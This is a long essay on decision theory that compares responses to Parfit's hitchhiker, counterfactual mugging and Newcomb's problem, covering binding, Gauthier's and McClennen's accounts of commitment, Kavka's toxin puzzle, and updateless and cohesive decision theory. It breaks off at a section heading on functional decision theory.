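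Gauthier objects to the self-interest theory because it implies that being rational could leave a person worse off. Parfit replies that someone might equally reward crazy reasoning about evidence, and the reward would not make that reasoning sound. This is a good answer to the view that a reward alone can make a way of thinking rational. It fits the hitchhiker less well, because the driver wants the fare and does not care how the traveller reasons.

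### Binding oneself before the toss

An agent that judges each act by its effects still has reason to control its later acts if it can do so early enough. If it hears of Omega's game before the toss and before Omega makes its prediction, it can sign the contract from *Counterfactual Mugging*, which imposes a $1,000 penalty for refusing Omega. Omega will then predict that the agent pays, so signing has an expected value of $4,950. Without the contract, the agent knows it would refuse on tails, so not signing is worth nothing. The agent should be willing to pay any fee below $4,950 for the contract, and any penalty above $100 would make it pay Omega.

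Parfit's traveller could use the same device. An enforceable penalty of more than $1,000 for keeping the fare would make it cheaper to pay than to refuse once in town. If the driver never makes mistakes, this penalty saves the traveller $999,000.

An agent that has already seen tails has no reason to sign the contract. It loses nothing by refusing to pay, and signing would only make refusal expensive. The same reasoning that would have led it to sign before the toss now leads it to keep its money.

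The timing of the prediction also matters. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. A causal decision theorist cannot influence that forecast, so they take both boxes even if they can bind themselves, and usually leave with $1,000. Similarly, if Omega has already made its prediction when the agent hears of the counterfactual mugging game, signing cannot affect whether Omega pays on heads. It can only make the agent pay on tails, at an expected cost of $50, so a causal decision theorist will not sign, even before the toss. An evidential decision theorist will sign, because signing is evidence that Omega predicted payment.

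An agent could change itself instead of signing a contract. Parfit mentions developing habits, changing jobs and reading certain books as ways to change one's motives. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, someone who worked on self-modifying AI systems argued that any agent that refuses in such situations will modify itself to pay. Another commenter replied that one can precommit only before the toss, while Omega asks for the money after it. Both points hold, but at different times. An agent that expects such an offer has reason to become a payer if it can do so before the prediction. An agent that has already seen tails would lose $100 if it became one before answering. If it expected more offers, it could keep the $100 and change itself afterwards, but Nesov's deal happens only once.

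Whether to become a payer also depends on which predictors the agent expects to meet. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Being a payer is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and being a refuser is worth *p* × $10,000. Becoming a payer is better only if *p* is below about 0.33.

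Another option is to change what the agent wants, as Wolfgang Schwarz proposes in the blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his example, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald would pay to avoid exposure, Stormy has reason to go ahead. If he is too proud to submit and would rather ruin them both, refusing is rational for him, and Stormy does better to leave him alone. To build an agent that succeeds in a world like ours, Schwarz would make it a causal decision theorist that cares what happens to others.

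In the same way, a traveller who comes to care enough about keeping promises will get the ride and not regret paying. But this solution gives the traveller a new desire, so it does not show that the original selfish traveller should pay. It also helps little with Omega, since wanting to hand over money after losing a coin toss would be an odd desire to cultivate. Schwarz's agent would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

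### "Why ain't you rich?"

In Newcomb's problem, people who take only one box usually end up far richer than people who take both. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper phrase the challenge this poses to causal decision theorists as "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" They answer that a predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. One-boxers get the million because of how the predictor chose to treat them, so their wealth does not show that taking one box was rational.

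Meacham finds this answer unsatisfying because it shows only that causal decision theorists are consistent. An evidential decision theorist will say that if an act is predictably rewarded in advance, it is the rational act.

The reply is most convincing in a quiz-show story that *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) quotes from Viger, Hefer and Viger. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, interviews two contestants. The first, a single parent, takes one box and wins the million. Cassandra asks the second only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, which she is. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000, muttering that she would have got nothing if she had taken only the opaque box.

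Neal points out that the student could have worked out beforehand that the box was empty, because philosophy students overwhelmingly take both. Taking one box would have earned her nothing. She is poorer than the parent because of the group she belongs to, not because she chose badly among her options. This reply is less convincing when the prediction depends on the agent's own reasoning, as it does with Omega and the driver, because a traveller who reasoned differently would have got the ride.

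Causal decision theorists have also argued that wealth does not favour their evidential rivals. Gibbard and Harper used the transparent boxes, where followers of both standard theories usually get only $1,000. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, which Meacham discusses, evidential decision theorists do worse than causal ones. The Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether they will win the bet.

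A causal decision theorist ignores the announcement and bets on the Yankees, gaining 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game on average, or $7 over the series. An evidential decision theorist bets on the Red Sox whatever the announcement, because a winning bet on them pays $2 rather than $1 and a losing bet loses $1 rather than $2, and can expect to lose $7 over the series.

These examples weaken the case for evidential decision theory, but they do not support refusing to pay the driver or Omega. The transparent boxes extend the challenge to both standard theories, because the people who leave the thousand are the ones who end up rich.

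Schwarz answers the challenge by asking how to measure success. Among agents who face the same boxes with the same contents, those who take both always get $1,000 more. Agents who leave the thousand do better only if the comparison also counts how often each kind of agent finds the million. Schwarz agrees that this wider comparison makes sense for an engineer deciding which agent to build. But the engineer's answer would depend on the environment, because someone might set out to punish agents that follow the payers' theory. He thinks a more adequate test is which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however those problems came about, though he admits he cannot prove that this test is better.

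Schwarz's main example is a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The choice arises only once, and paying has no effect on future blackmailers. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, since this victim already faces blackmail.

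A commenter pointed out that paying may also be the best policy if the blackmailer makes mistakes and the demand is small. Suppose the demand is $1 and exposure does $100,000 of harm, which is the commenter's figure. If *a* is the chance of blackmail for a person who would pay and *b* the chance for a person who would refuse, paying costs *a* × $1 on average and refusing costs *b* × $100,000. Refusing is the better policy only if *b* is less than one hundred-thousandth of *a*. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could be that reliable without being perfect, and his example needs only that.

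The example makes refusing look absurd, but Schwarz concedes that it is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Nor can either side prove from such premises that its way of measuring success is the right one. Anyone who compares agents only once they face the same choice has already assumed that how they got there does not matter, which payers deny.

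### The Binding Principle

Another defence of the standard theories blames the agent's inability to commit itself. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) develops this defence for puzzles about infinity. In one of them, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them all to Eve within two minutes, at shorter and shorter intervals. The first piece is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. The whole apple is worth 1 to Eve, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will have to leave Eden, which is worth −10.

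Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, taking one more makes her slightly better off, because one piece cannot turn a finite number of pieces taken into an infinite one. She therefore takes every piece and ends at 1 − 10 = −9, although she would have ended at 0 by taking none. If she could commit to stopping after 100 pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that her choices are not at fault and that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind".

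Meacham generalises this as the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. The three authors confirmed to him that they held this view. Elga pointed out that the principle needs a restriction. Without one, it would apply even to a rule on which agents should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they cannot. The rule's absurd results would not count against it, because they affect only agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham suggests applying the principle only to rules that depend solely on the agent's current beliefs, desires and options.

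Binding here means having an extra option, such as Nesov's contract, that leads to the same outcome as following a chosen plan. It does not mean unusual willpower, since an agent that always follows a standard theory could not use willpower to carry out a plan that the theory forbids.

The Binding Principle would excuse much of what refusers lose, because it does not count losses against a theory when the people who follow it had no chance to bind themselves. The traveller could have signed a contract in the desert, and an agent with enough warning could have signed one before meeting Omega. But if Omega makes its prediction before the agent has any chance to bind itself, a causal decision theorist will not sign, and so does no better with the power to bind than without it. The principle then excuses the evidential decision theorist but not the causal one, as it does in Meacham's version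 of Newcomb's problem, where the prediction is made before birth.

### Meacham's objection and how far it reaches

Meacham rejects the principle because giving an agent the power to bind itself creates a different decision problem. If a theory leads people to disaster when they cannot bind themselves, it is no defence that they would have been fine in some other situation.

He compares the principle with an earlier defence of causal decision theory. In a case called Death in Damascus, a man must choose between going to Damascus and going to Aleppo, knowing that Death will be waiting in the city Death has predicted he will choose. If the man is a causal decision theorist, any reason to think that he will go to Aleppo is a reason to prefer Damascus, and vice versa. In Reed Richter's version, the man starts halfway between the cities and wanders back and forth for four hours before he has to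 head for the nearer one.

Defenders of causal decision theory replied that the instability tends to go away if the man can choose a mixed act, letting a chance device, such as a coin, decide for him. Meacham answers that a man with such a device is in a much better position than one without it. With a coin whose result Death cannot predict, he has a 50% chance of survival, and without one he has almost none. A theory of rational choice also has to work for people who lack such a coin, just as it has to work for people who are not omniscient.

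Meacham would not count a bad result against any particular decision rule if no rule could avoid it without the agent binding themselves beforehand. But some rules do avoid it, including his own, under which agents do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do. He still allows that a standard theory may be the most plausible one overall, but he counts its losses against it as one consideration among others.

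His objection applies directly to counterfactual mugging, because Nesov ruled out any chance to prepare. Anyone who defends refusal by pointing to a contract the agent could have signed earlier is defending it in a different case. The objection does not affect Parfit's and Schwarz's defence, because neither relies on the Binding Principle. They hold that refusing is rational even for an agent that had no chance to prepare.

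The objection also matters more in some cases than in others. Eve can see her loss coming, and she makes it certain by taking every piece. The traveller who would refuse to pay dies in the desert unless the driver makes a mistake. The agent that refuses Omega on tails loses nothing. It did worse only in an average taken before the toss, and Nesov himself wrote that from the agent's current position paying "seems absurd". The Binding Principle is about counterintuitive results, and people who share Nesov's reaction will not find refusing Omega counterintuitive.

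Meacham's other reason for counting such losses against a theory does not depend on anyone's intuitions about refusing. The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked when following a decision rule is best by the rule's own standards. An evidential decision theorist who has not yet seen the transparent boxes expects people who always take one box to end up richer, so by the theory's own standards it would be better to follow a different rule. Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget something, change their desires or depart from the rule, since these would explain the mismatch without any fault in the rule. None of these explanations applies to the transparent boxes, so he takes the result as a reason to look for a better rule. Parfit accepts a similar result for the self-interest theory but does not count it as a defect, because he thinks a theory can be the best one even if it would be better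 for people not to believe it.

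## The case for paying because of a good disposition or plan

David Gauthier sees the losses of people who follow the self-interest theory as a reason to look for another theory. He accepts the theory's aim but denies that each act has to serve it directly. He argues that if judging every act by its consequences makes a person's life go worse, that person has misunderstood what their aim gives them reason to do. On this view, the traveller who has reached town has good reason to pay.

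### How readable people are

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts David Hume's story about two neighbouring farmers. One farmer's crops ripen next week and the other's a week later, and each would do better if they brought in both harvests together. The farmer who harvests first is about to sell his land and retire to Florida, so his reputation no longer matters to him, and he is indifferent to his neighbour. Once she has helped him, helping her would be work with no benefit to him. She knows this, so she doesn't help him, and each harvests alone.

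The farmer is in the same position as Parfit's traveller, because he is a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. Gauthier drew a general conclusion from such cases in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, a disposition to cooperate with others who share it gives a person the highest utility they can practically attain in dealing with them. Acquiring the disposition is therefore rational, and so is acting on it.

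The argument depends on people being at least partly readable. If nobody could detect a cheat, it would be best to seem trustworthy and break promises whenever that paid. How readable people must be depends on the stakes. In one version of the harvest, Gauthier gives the farmer a payoff of 8 if he returns the help, 10 if he takes it and gives none, and 5 if he harvests alone. Let *a* be the chance that the neighbour judges his disposition correctly and treats him accordingly. Then:

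EU(trustworthy) = *a* × 8 + (1 − *a*) × 5

EU(untrustworthy) = *a* × 5 + (1 − *a*) × 10

Being trustworthy is better if *a* is above 0.625. In the desert the threshold was barely above one half, because the ride is worth much more than the fare. The neighbour must also be willing to risk helping him. She gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he does not, and 9 if she never helps him, so she will help only if she is more than 90% sure that he will return it.

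Strangers can read each other to some extent. In a 1993 experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, people talked for half an hour and then played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if neither defects. They predicted their partners' choices more accurately than chance. Even a small advantage over chance would make trustworthiness the better disposition in the desert, but it might not be enough for a neighbour who has to be 90% sure.

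Gauthier later gave up the claim that people cannot deceive each other, and argued that the benefit of being able to promise sincerely outweighs the burden of keeping promises. Parfit asks what that benefit could be for someone who could get away with insincerity, and concludes that Gauthier needs the claim he gave up. In his 1994 article, Gauthier limits the argument to situations where a person can expect to do better by being sincere than by deceiving, and he thinks such situations are common. The hitchhiker's situation is one of these by stipulation.

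### When to judge the disposition

Even if being trustworthy benefits an agent, keeping a promise may not be rational when breaking it would benefit them more. Gauthier originally argued that acting on a disposition is rational if the agent acquired it reasonably believing that it would make their life go better. Parfit replies with a story about two people on a desert island who cannot hide their intentions from each other. One has a bomb and keeps threatening to explode it, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does so. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for the other man to refuse and die.

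Gauthier accepted this at first, writing "We are unmoved", but later added the condition that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made their life go better. The islander no longer has reason to believe this, so he may hand over the coconut. The traveller in town still does, because someone who would not have paid would have died in the desert.

Parfit then changes the story. Suppose the islander would have died long ago if he had not learned to ignore threats, and a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so on the revised view he should still refuse and die. Parfit thinks loyalty to a disposition has some appeal when it involves keeping promises, but makes little sense here. Gauthier would have to agree that it is now rational for the islander to get rid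 of the disposition if he can. Parfit sees no reason why acting on the disposition must be rational if keeping it would be irrational.

The islander could perhaps have learned to ignore threats except when ignoring them would be disastrous. But Gauthier granted that any exception might make the disposition less valuable in advance. Parfit adds that anyone who allows exceptions for threats must also allow them for promises, which would undermine Gauthier's argument for trustworthiness.

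To avoid the problem, Gauthier could say that acting on a disposition is rational only if having it is good for the agent at the time. This would save the islander, but it would no longer support paying the driver. Being trustworthy helps the traveller while negotiating in the desert, but once in town they would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to keep the fare. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier wrote that a trustworthy person "is not able, given her disposition", to take advantage of such exceptions. Parfit answers that an islander who could not bring himself to hand over the coconut would still be acting irrationally.

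The table applies the three versions of Gauthier's view to the traveller and to an agent that, before Omega's prediction, acquired a disposition to pay. We assume that each disposition concerns only one deal.

| When having the disposition must be good for the agent | Traveller in town | Agent facing Omega after tails |
|---|---|---|
| In prospect, when the agent acquires it | Pay | Pay |
| Over the agent's life, as far as the agent can now tell | Pay | Refuse |
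| At the time of acting | Refuse | Refuse |

Gauthier also had to explain why anyone should accept his view. He originally argued that people do better if they believe it, so according to the self-interest theory it is rational for them to adopt it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that the two views are incompatible, so if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's view must be false. Kagan added that if the self-interest theory is false, it does not matter which beliefs are rational according to it.

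Gauthier stopped using the self-interest theory as a premise, but Parfit thinks Gauthier still confuses the benefits of a belief with its truth in the revised argument. Gauthier had agreed that false beliefs about rationality would stay false even if a demon rewarded people for holding them.

In his 1994 article, Gauthier answers his critics by denying that acts have a standard independent of how anyone reasons, as beliefs do in truth. The critics assume that there is such a standard, namely whether an act makes the agent's life go best from then on. Gauthier instead judges ways of deliberating by how well the agent's life goes if the agent uses them, counting the acts they make possible as well as the acts they select. A readiness to return help is better by this test because it lets the agent give a sincere assurance. On his view, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports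 it. Parfit finished his paper the same year and did not try to take account of Gauthier's latest work.

Gauthier argues that an account on which rational deliberation defeats its own aim is worse than one on which it does not, but he does not claim that his critics contradict themselves. His 1994 account also avoids Parfit's objection about the drugged man who burns his manuscripts, because no rational deliberation would lead the man to do that. The remaining dispute is over whether an act can be rational or irrational independently of the way of deliberating that supports it.

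### When to keep a commitment

The 1994 account is about commitments, which are assurances and intentions that a person could not sincerely give or form while planning to do something else. Gauthier does not think people should keep all of them. Suppose someone promises to meet an acquaintance "come what may", forgetting that they need the time to prepare for an important interview. If the meeting hardly matters, they should break the promise. But someone who offers $100 for an object and then realises that the seller would have taken $50 should still pay the $100. Sellers would not deal with buyers who refused to pay whenever they realised they could have made a better offer for themselves.

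Gauthier therefore has the agent compare how well its life will go if it keeps a commitment with how well it would have gone had it never made one. If keeping the commitment is at least as good, it is rational to keep it. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and the agent should do whatever is best now. A traveller who pays is still far better off than if they had made no commitment and been left in the desert, so they should pay, even after learning that the driver would have accepted half.

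Most threats fail this test. In another of Gauthier's stories, two farmers maintain a shared lane, and one plans to stop helping because the other would have to keep it up anyway. The second farmer threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane, which is worse for him than maintaining it alone. Carrying out the threat would therefore be irrational, and a rational person who knows this cannot sincerely make it. Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out failed threats, including nuclear ones, but he withdraws that defence here.

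The test does not clearly resolve Parfit's revised island story. The islander would have died long ago without his policy of ignoring threats, so even if he is blown up now, he has fared better than if he had never adopted it.

### Intending to drink the toxin

Gauthier's argument assumes that a person can sincerely intend to do something that will only make them worse off when the time comes. Kavka (1983) tests this assumption in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether they have the intention, and if they do, the money will be in the bank by ten in the morning. They may then decide not to drink the toxin and still keep the money. The contract forbids hypnosis, deliberate forgetting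 and outside incentives, such as hiring someone to kill them if they do not drink.

A person who plans tonight to drop the intention in the morning does not intend to drink. Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for acting, so people cannot create one just by giving themselves an order. Here the person has every reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they like, just as they cannot believe whatever they like.

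Gauthier thinks that a good reason to form an intention can also be a reason to carry it out. By this standard, drinking the toxin is rational, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. He asks the reader to imagine a person who can win the money only by spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube that will deliver the toxin in the morning. He argues that submitting to this would be worth a million dollars, so it must be rational simply to decide to drink and avoid the unpleasant night.

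A critic can agree that making that decision would be good and still deny that drinking is rational. Gauthier replies that a rational person would then have to get around their own rationality to receive the money.

According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree with Kavka that ordinary rational agents could not form the intention to drink just by making a decision. Gauthier and Edward McClennen are the most prominent dissenters. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that Gauthier's defence of drinking fails.

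Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (2002) gives an everyday example that favours Gauthier. Someone accepts $30 now in return for mowing a lawn over the next ten weeks. They can agree sincerely, and few people would call them irrational for then mowing the lawn. But most people who keep such agreements care about honesty or their reputation, so the example is weaker evidence about a purely selfish agent with no reputation to protect.

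Mintoff also quotes the philosopher Howard Sobel, who suggests that a critic would find it magical for an intention to make an act rational. Sobel himself proposes that a person might make a decision irrevocable by willpower alone, as if handcuffing themselves to a stove to avoid answering the door. Mintoff replies that this would make the person unable to act otherwise, which is different from intending to act as they had decided. If the traveller paid because of such an irrevocable decision, paying would no longer be a choice that could be rational or irrational.

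Parfit's driver judges sincerity, so the traveller faces Kavka's problem directly. A driver who perfectly predicts whether the traveller will pay is harder to satisfy than Kavka's billionaire, because the traveller must actually pay, not just intend to. Omega also predicts what the agent would do, so the agent need not have formed any intention before the coin is tossed.

### Resolute choice

McClennen also thinks it is rational to drink the toxin. His resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out, even if a fresh comparison at the time of acting would favour something else. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) argues that people who follow the standard theory of rational choice cannot treat a rule as a real constraint, so they have to settle for a second-best outcome. In his version of the toxin case, the scanner also tests whether the person can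 carry out the plan. A resolute chooser passes, drinks the toxin and gets the million.

McClennen sees this as coordination between a person's earlier and later selves. The evening self wants a plan that the afternoon self will carry out, but the afternoon self would rather not be ill. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, he wants the plan to be defensible both when it is made and when it is carried out. In town, the traveller could defend paying on the grounds that they would have died if they had been unable to keep to a plan. But this defence compares the whole plan with having no plan, so it will not persuade someone who thinks that only the remaining options matter.

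A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a stricter position, called strong resolution, which holds that people should rank their options as they did when they made the resolution. The handout objects that this leaves the agent too little to do when acting and makes the agent like a machine locked into its plan.

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, counts McClennen's account among "strategic" views, which treat decisions as tools for managing reluctant future selves. Ferrero thinks such tools resemble precommitments and do not explain how an ordinary decision guides a person. Ferrero holds that a past decision saves a person from deliberating again, but that they may rely on it only if they have good grounds to believe that deliberating again would lead to the same result. A selfish traveller in town knows that it would favour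 keeping the fare, so their decision in the desert to pay would not bind them.

### Bratman on plans and regret

Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, agrees with McClennen that plans should influence later choices, but thinks one should not drink the toxin. People make plans because deliberation takes time and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. Plans would not serve these purposes if people reconsidered them at every opportunity. Suppose someone decides to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, then finds that the theatre tickets cost more than expected. It may be reasonable to buy a ticket without reconsidering, even if reconsidering would have led to a different choice.

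Bratman assesses habits of reconsidering by their long-term effects, and holds that good habits can justify keeping to a plan in a particular case. This view faces a difficulty that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised about moral rules. If people should keep promises because the rule of keeping them has good consequences, it is hard to see why they should keep a promise when breaking it would clearly have better consequences. Smart called keeping to the rule in such a case "superstitious rule-worship".

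To avoid this, Bratman limits how far good habits can justify keeping to a plan. A person must reconsider if doing so is obviously worthwhile and they have no special reason to distrust their judgement. By the afternoon, the person with the million can see that drinking the toxin would only make them ill, so they should not drink it. McClennen would apply a useful policy of sticking to plans even then, which Bratman regards as a form of habit-worship. On Bratman's view, the traveller should keep the fare too, because in town the advantage of refusing to pay is equally obvious.

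Bratman suggests that McClennen's position may suit a designer of artificial planning systems, who chooses the strategies that work best overall and does not have to justify each resulting act from the system's point of view. Schwarz draws the same distinction between choosing a strategy and justifying an act in his answer to "Why ain't you rich?"

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) holds that it can be rational to keep to a policy despite a present preference to break it. In his example, someone who wants to work after dinner has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine, but during dinner they briefly prefer a second. It can be rational for them to refuse it because they know they would later regret drinking it and be glad to have refused.

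This appeal to regret does not support drinking the toxin. Someone who doesn't drink it ends up rich and healthy, and has nothing to regret. A selfish traveller who doesn't pay the driver is also unlikely to regret it.

Bratman and Gauthier both reject the idea that people should approach every choice as if they had never made a plan. They disagree about what can justify keeping to a plan when abandoning it would leave the person better off. Gauthier asks whether the person is better off than if they had never committed themselves, and counts benefits they have already received, such as the ride or the million. Bratman asks how the options look now and how the person expects to feel about them later, so benefits already secured no longer favour one option over another.

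### Extending these views to Omega

Nesov's agent learns of the game only after the toss, so it has made no promise, formed no intention and adopted no plan. On Gauthier's 1994 account, an agent with no relevant commitment does whatever is best from now on, so this agent keeps its $100. On McClennen's theory, it has no plan to carry out. These views can support paying only if they apply to something other than an actual earlier commitment to pay.

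On Gauthier's account, even an earlier commitment would not justify paying. Suppose the agent had resolved before the toss to pay, and Omega had predicted this. After tails, keeping the resolution leaves the agent $100 worse off than if it had never made one, so it should refuse. Gauthier does not discuss Omega, but he describes a farmer with the same problem, who could exchange help with a neighbour at harvest. Exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Before he knows which, exchanging help has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4. If he is unlucky, returning the help leaves him with 0 instead of the 5 he would have had from harvesting alone, so he should not return it. He could promise to help only if he is lucky, but his neighbour would then expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping and 9 from staying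 at home, so she would refuse.

Gauthier once held a view that would avoid this result. On that view, an agent should keep any commitment that was reasonable given what it knew when it made the commitment. The unlucky farmer would return the help, and an agent that had resolved to pay Omega would pay. Gauthier abandoned this view because the agent now knows that the commitment has made its life go worse. He accepts that the original estimate may have been reasonable, but thinks that acting on it now would ignore this knowledge. He concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee acts that look best from every point in time.

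A general policy could still support paying. Gauthier gives the example of a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. He counts retaliation as rational even when it loses the firm money, provided the firm is still better off than if it had never had the policy. He excludes "apocalyptic" threats, which would lose the agent more if carried out than the whole policy could gain. By the same reasoning, an agent with a policy of honouring favourable gambles could rationally pay Omega if the policy had earned it more than $100 elsewhere. But Parfit's objection to the islander's loyalty applies too, because the agent would keep those earlier winnings even if it refused to pay.

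Resolute choice supports paying if a plan needs to be justified only when the agent adopts it. If the plan must also be defensible when the agent acts, an agent who has seen tails cannot defend it the way the rescued traveller can, because the plan has brought the agent only a loss. Bratman's account favours refusing even if the agent planned to pay, because refusing is obviously better after tails and a selfish agent would not regret having refused.

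One could defend paying even when the agent never made a plan, by applying Gauthier's test for ways of deliberating to Omega's prediction. A way of deliberating that leads the agent to pay after tails is worth $4,950 before the toss, and Omega can predict its result even if the agent has never heard of the game. This argument requires no promise or intention, but it does require the agent to keep reasoning in the way that looked best before the toss, even after learning that the coin fell tails. Defenders of updateless choice accept that requirement, but by 1994 Gauthier no longer did.

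## The case for paying without any earlier commitment

Gauthier's and McClennen's theories give Nesov's agent no reason to pay Omega, because the agent has never committed itself to anything. Defenders of updateless choice think the agent needs no earlier commitment, because it can follow the best policy the first time it hears of the game.

### Updateless decision theory as a procedure

Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, proposed updateless decision theory five months after Nesov posted his puzzle. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) treats the agent as a computer program that takes everything it remembers and perceives as input and chooses an output. Dai asks what would follow if the program returned one output for that input instead of another. If a predictor runs the same program, or reasons about it accurately, a different output would also mean a different prediction.

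Dai improved the theory in 2010, and the later version is known as UDT 1.1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the calculation, which comes to four steps:

1. List the policies, meaning every way of assigning an act to each possible observation.
2. Use the prior to work out the expected utility of following each policy.
3. Pick the policy with the highest expected utility.
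4. Look up the act that this policy prescribes for the present observation, and do it.

The observation enters only at the last step, so an agent could do the rest once and remember the answer. In symbols, the value of a policy *f* is

EU(*f*) = the sum, over every possible history *E*, of M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

where M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent follows *f*. Dai attributes these probabilities to a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works. The theory therefore assumes that the agent can already tell how a policy bears on a prediction.

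For Parfit's hitchhiker, the only observation that matters is being in town, so there are two policies to compare: paying and not paying. With a driver who is right 99% of the time, paying is better by $979,010. Once in town, the traveller follows the better policy and pays. This holds even if the traveller never thought about the question in the desert, provided the driver could still predict the answer.

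Dai writes the mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that pays ends with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses keeps its $100 either way. Paying is better by $4,950 on average, so an agent that hears "tails" follows that policy and hands over the money. It still gives heads a weight of one half, although it now knows that the coin landed tails.

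Dai's original version of the theory also used the prior, but it chose only an act for the present observation, not a whole policy. That is enough for the hitchhiker and the mugging, where only one choice matters. It can fail when the payoff depends on several choices together, as in an example from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing. Suppose the agent thinks it presses green in the other round with probability *q*. Green is then worth *q* × $10 and red is worth (1 − *q*) × $5, so it presses red if *q* is below one third. An agent that compares whole policies presses green both times.

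### Meacham's cohesive rule

Meacham independently arrived at a similar rule while arguing against the Binding Principle. Under his "cohesive decision theory", agents do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do.

Meacham's version of a policy is a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem. A decision problem consists of the agent's credences (its degrees of belief), its utilities and the acts available to it. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS is

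CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(*w*ᵢ : CS) × iu(*w*ᵢ)

Here each *w*ᵢ is a way the world might be, ic gives the agent's initial credences, and iu gives its initial utilities. The agent does whatever the strategy with the highest total prescribes for its present problem.

The colon can be read evidentially or causally, and the reading affects whether the agent pays. On the evidential reading, following a strategy is evidence about what Omega predicted, so the agent pays. On the causal reading, the agent pays only if its strategy can influence the prediction. An agent using this reading takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born. By the same reasoning, it would refuse to pay an Omega whose prediction it could not influence. Judging policies by the prior therefore justifies paying only if the agent also has a theory on which its policy and the prediction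 vary together.

Meacham's second formula uses what the agent wants now and what it now thinks its initial credences might have been:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(*w*ⱼ : CS) × u(*w*ⱼ)

The agent's present utilities are u, and cr(icᵢ) is its present credence that icᵢ was its initial credence function. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that it would initially have considered Omega's coin fair, and 20% sure that it would have given heads only a 10% chance. Paying is worth $4,950 on the first assumption and 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100 = $910 on the second. The weighted average is 0.8 × $4,950 + 0.2 × $910 = $4,142, so the agent pays. Like the standard theories, this version depends only on the agent's current credences, utilities and options, so an agent whose desires have changed does not have to keep serving the old ones.

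In a footnote, Meacham distinguishes his rule from those of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen. Agents who follow his rule need no willpower, plans, foresight or earlier commitment. A cohesive agent can work out on the spot which strategy was best, so Nesov's ban on preparation doesn't affect it.

Meacham admits that the rule has odd results of its own. In one example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The calculation assumes that she will follow her strategy to the end, so going and not drinking has the highest value, and under the rule she should go. Someone choosing by ordinary expected utility would allow for the likely lapse and stay at home. The same assumption would be a mistake in the desert, because the driver responds to what the traveller will actually do. A traveller who adopts the policy of paying but is likely to weaken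 in town may still be left behind.

### Where functional decision theory agrees

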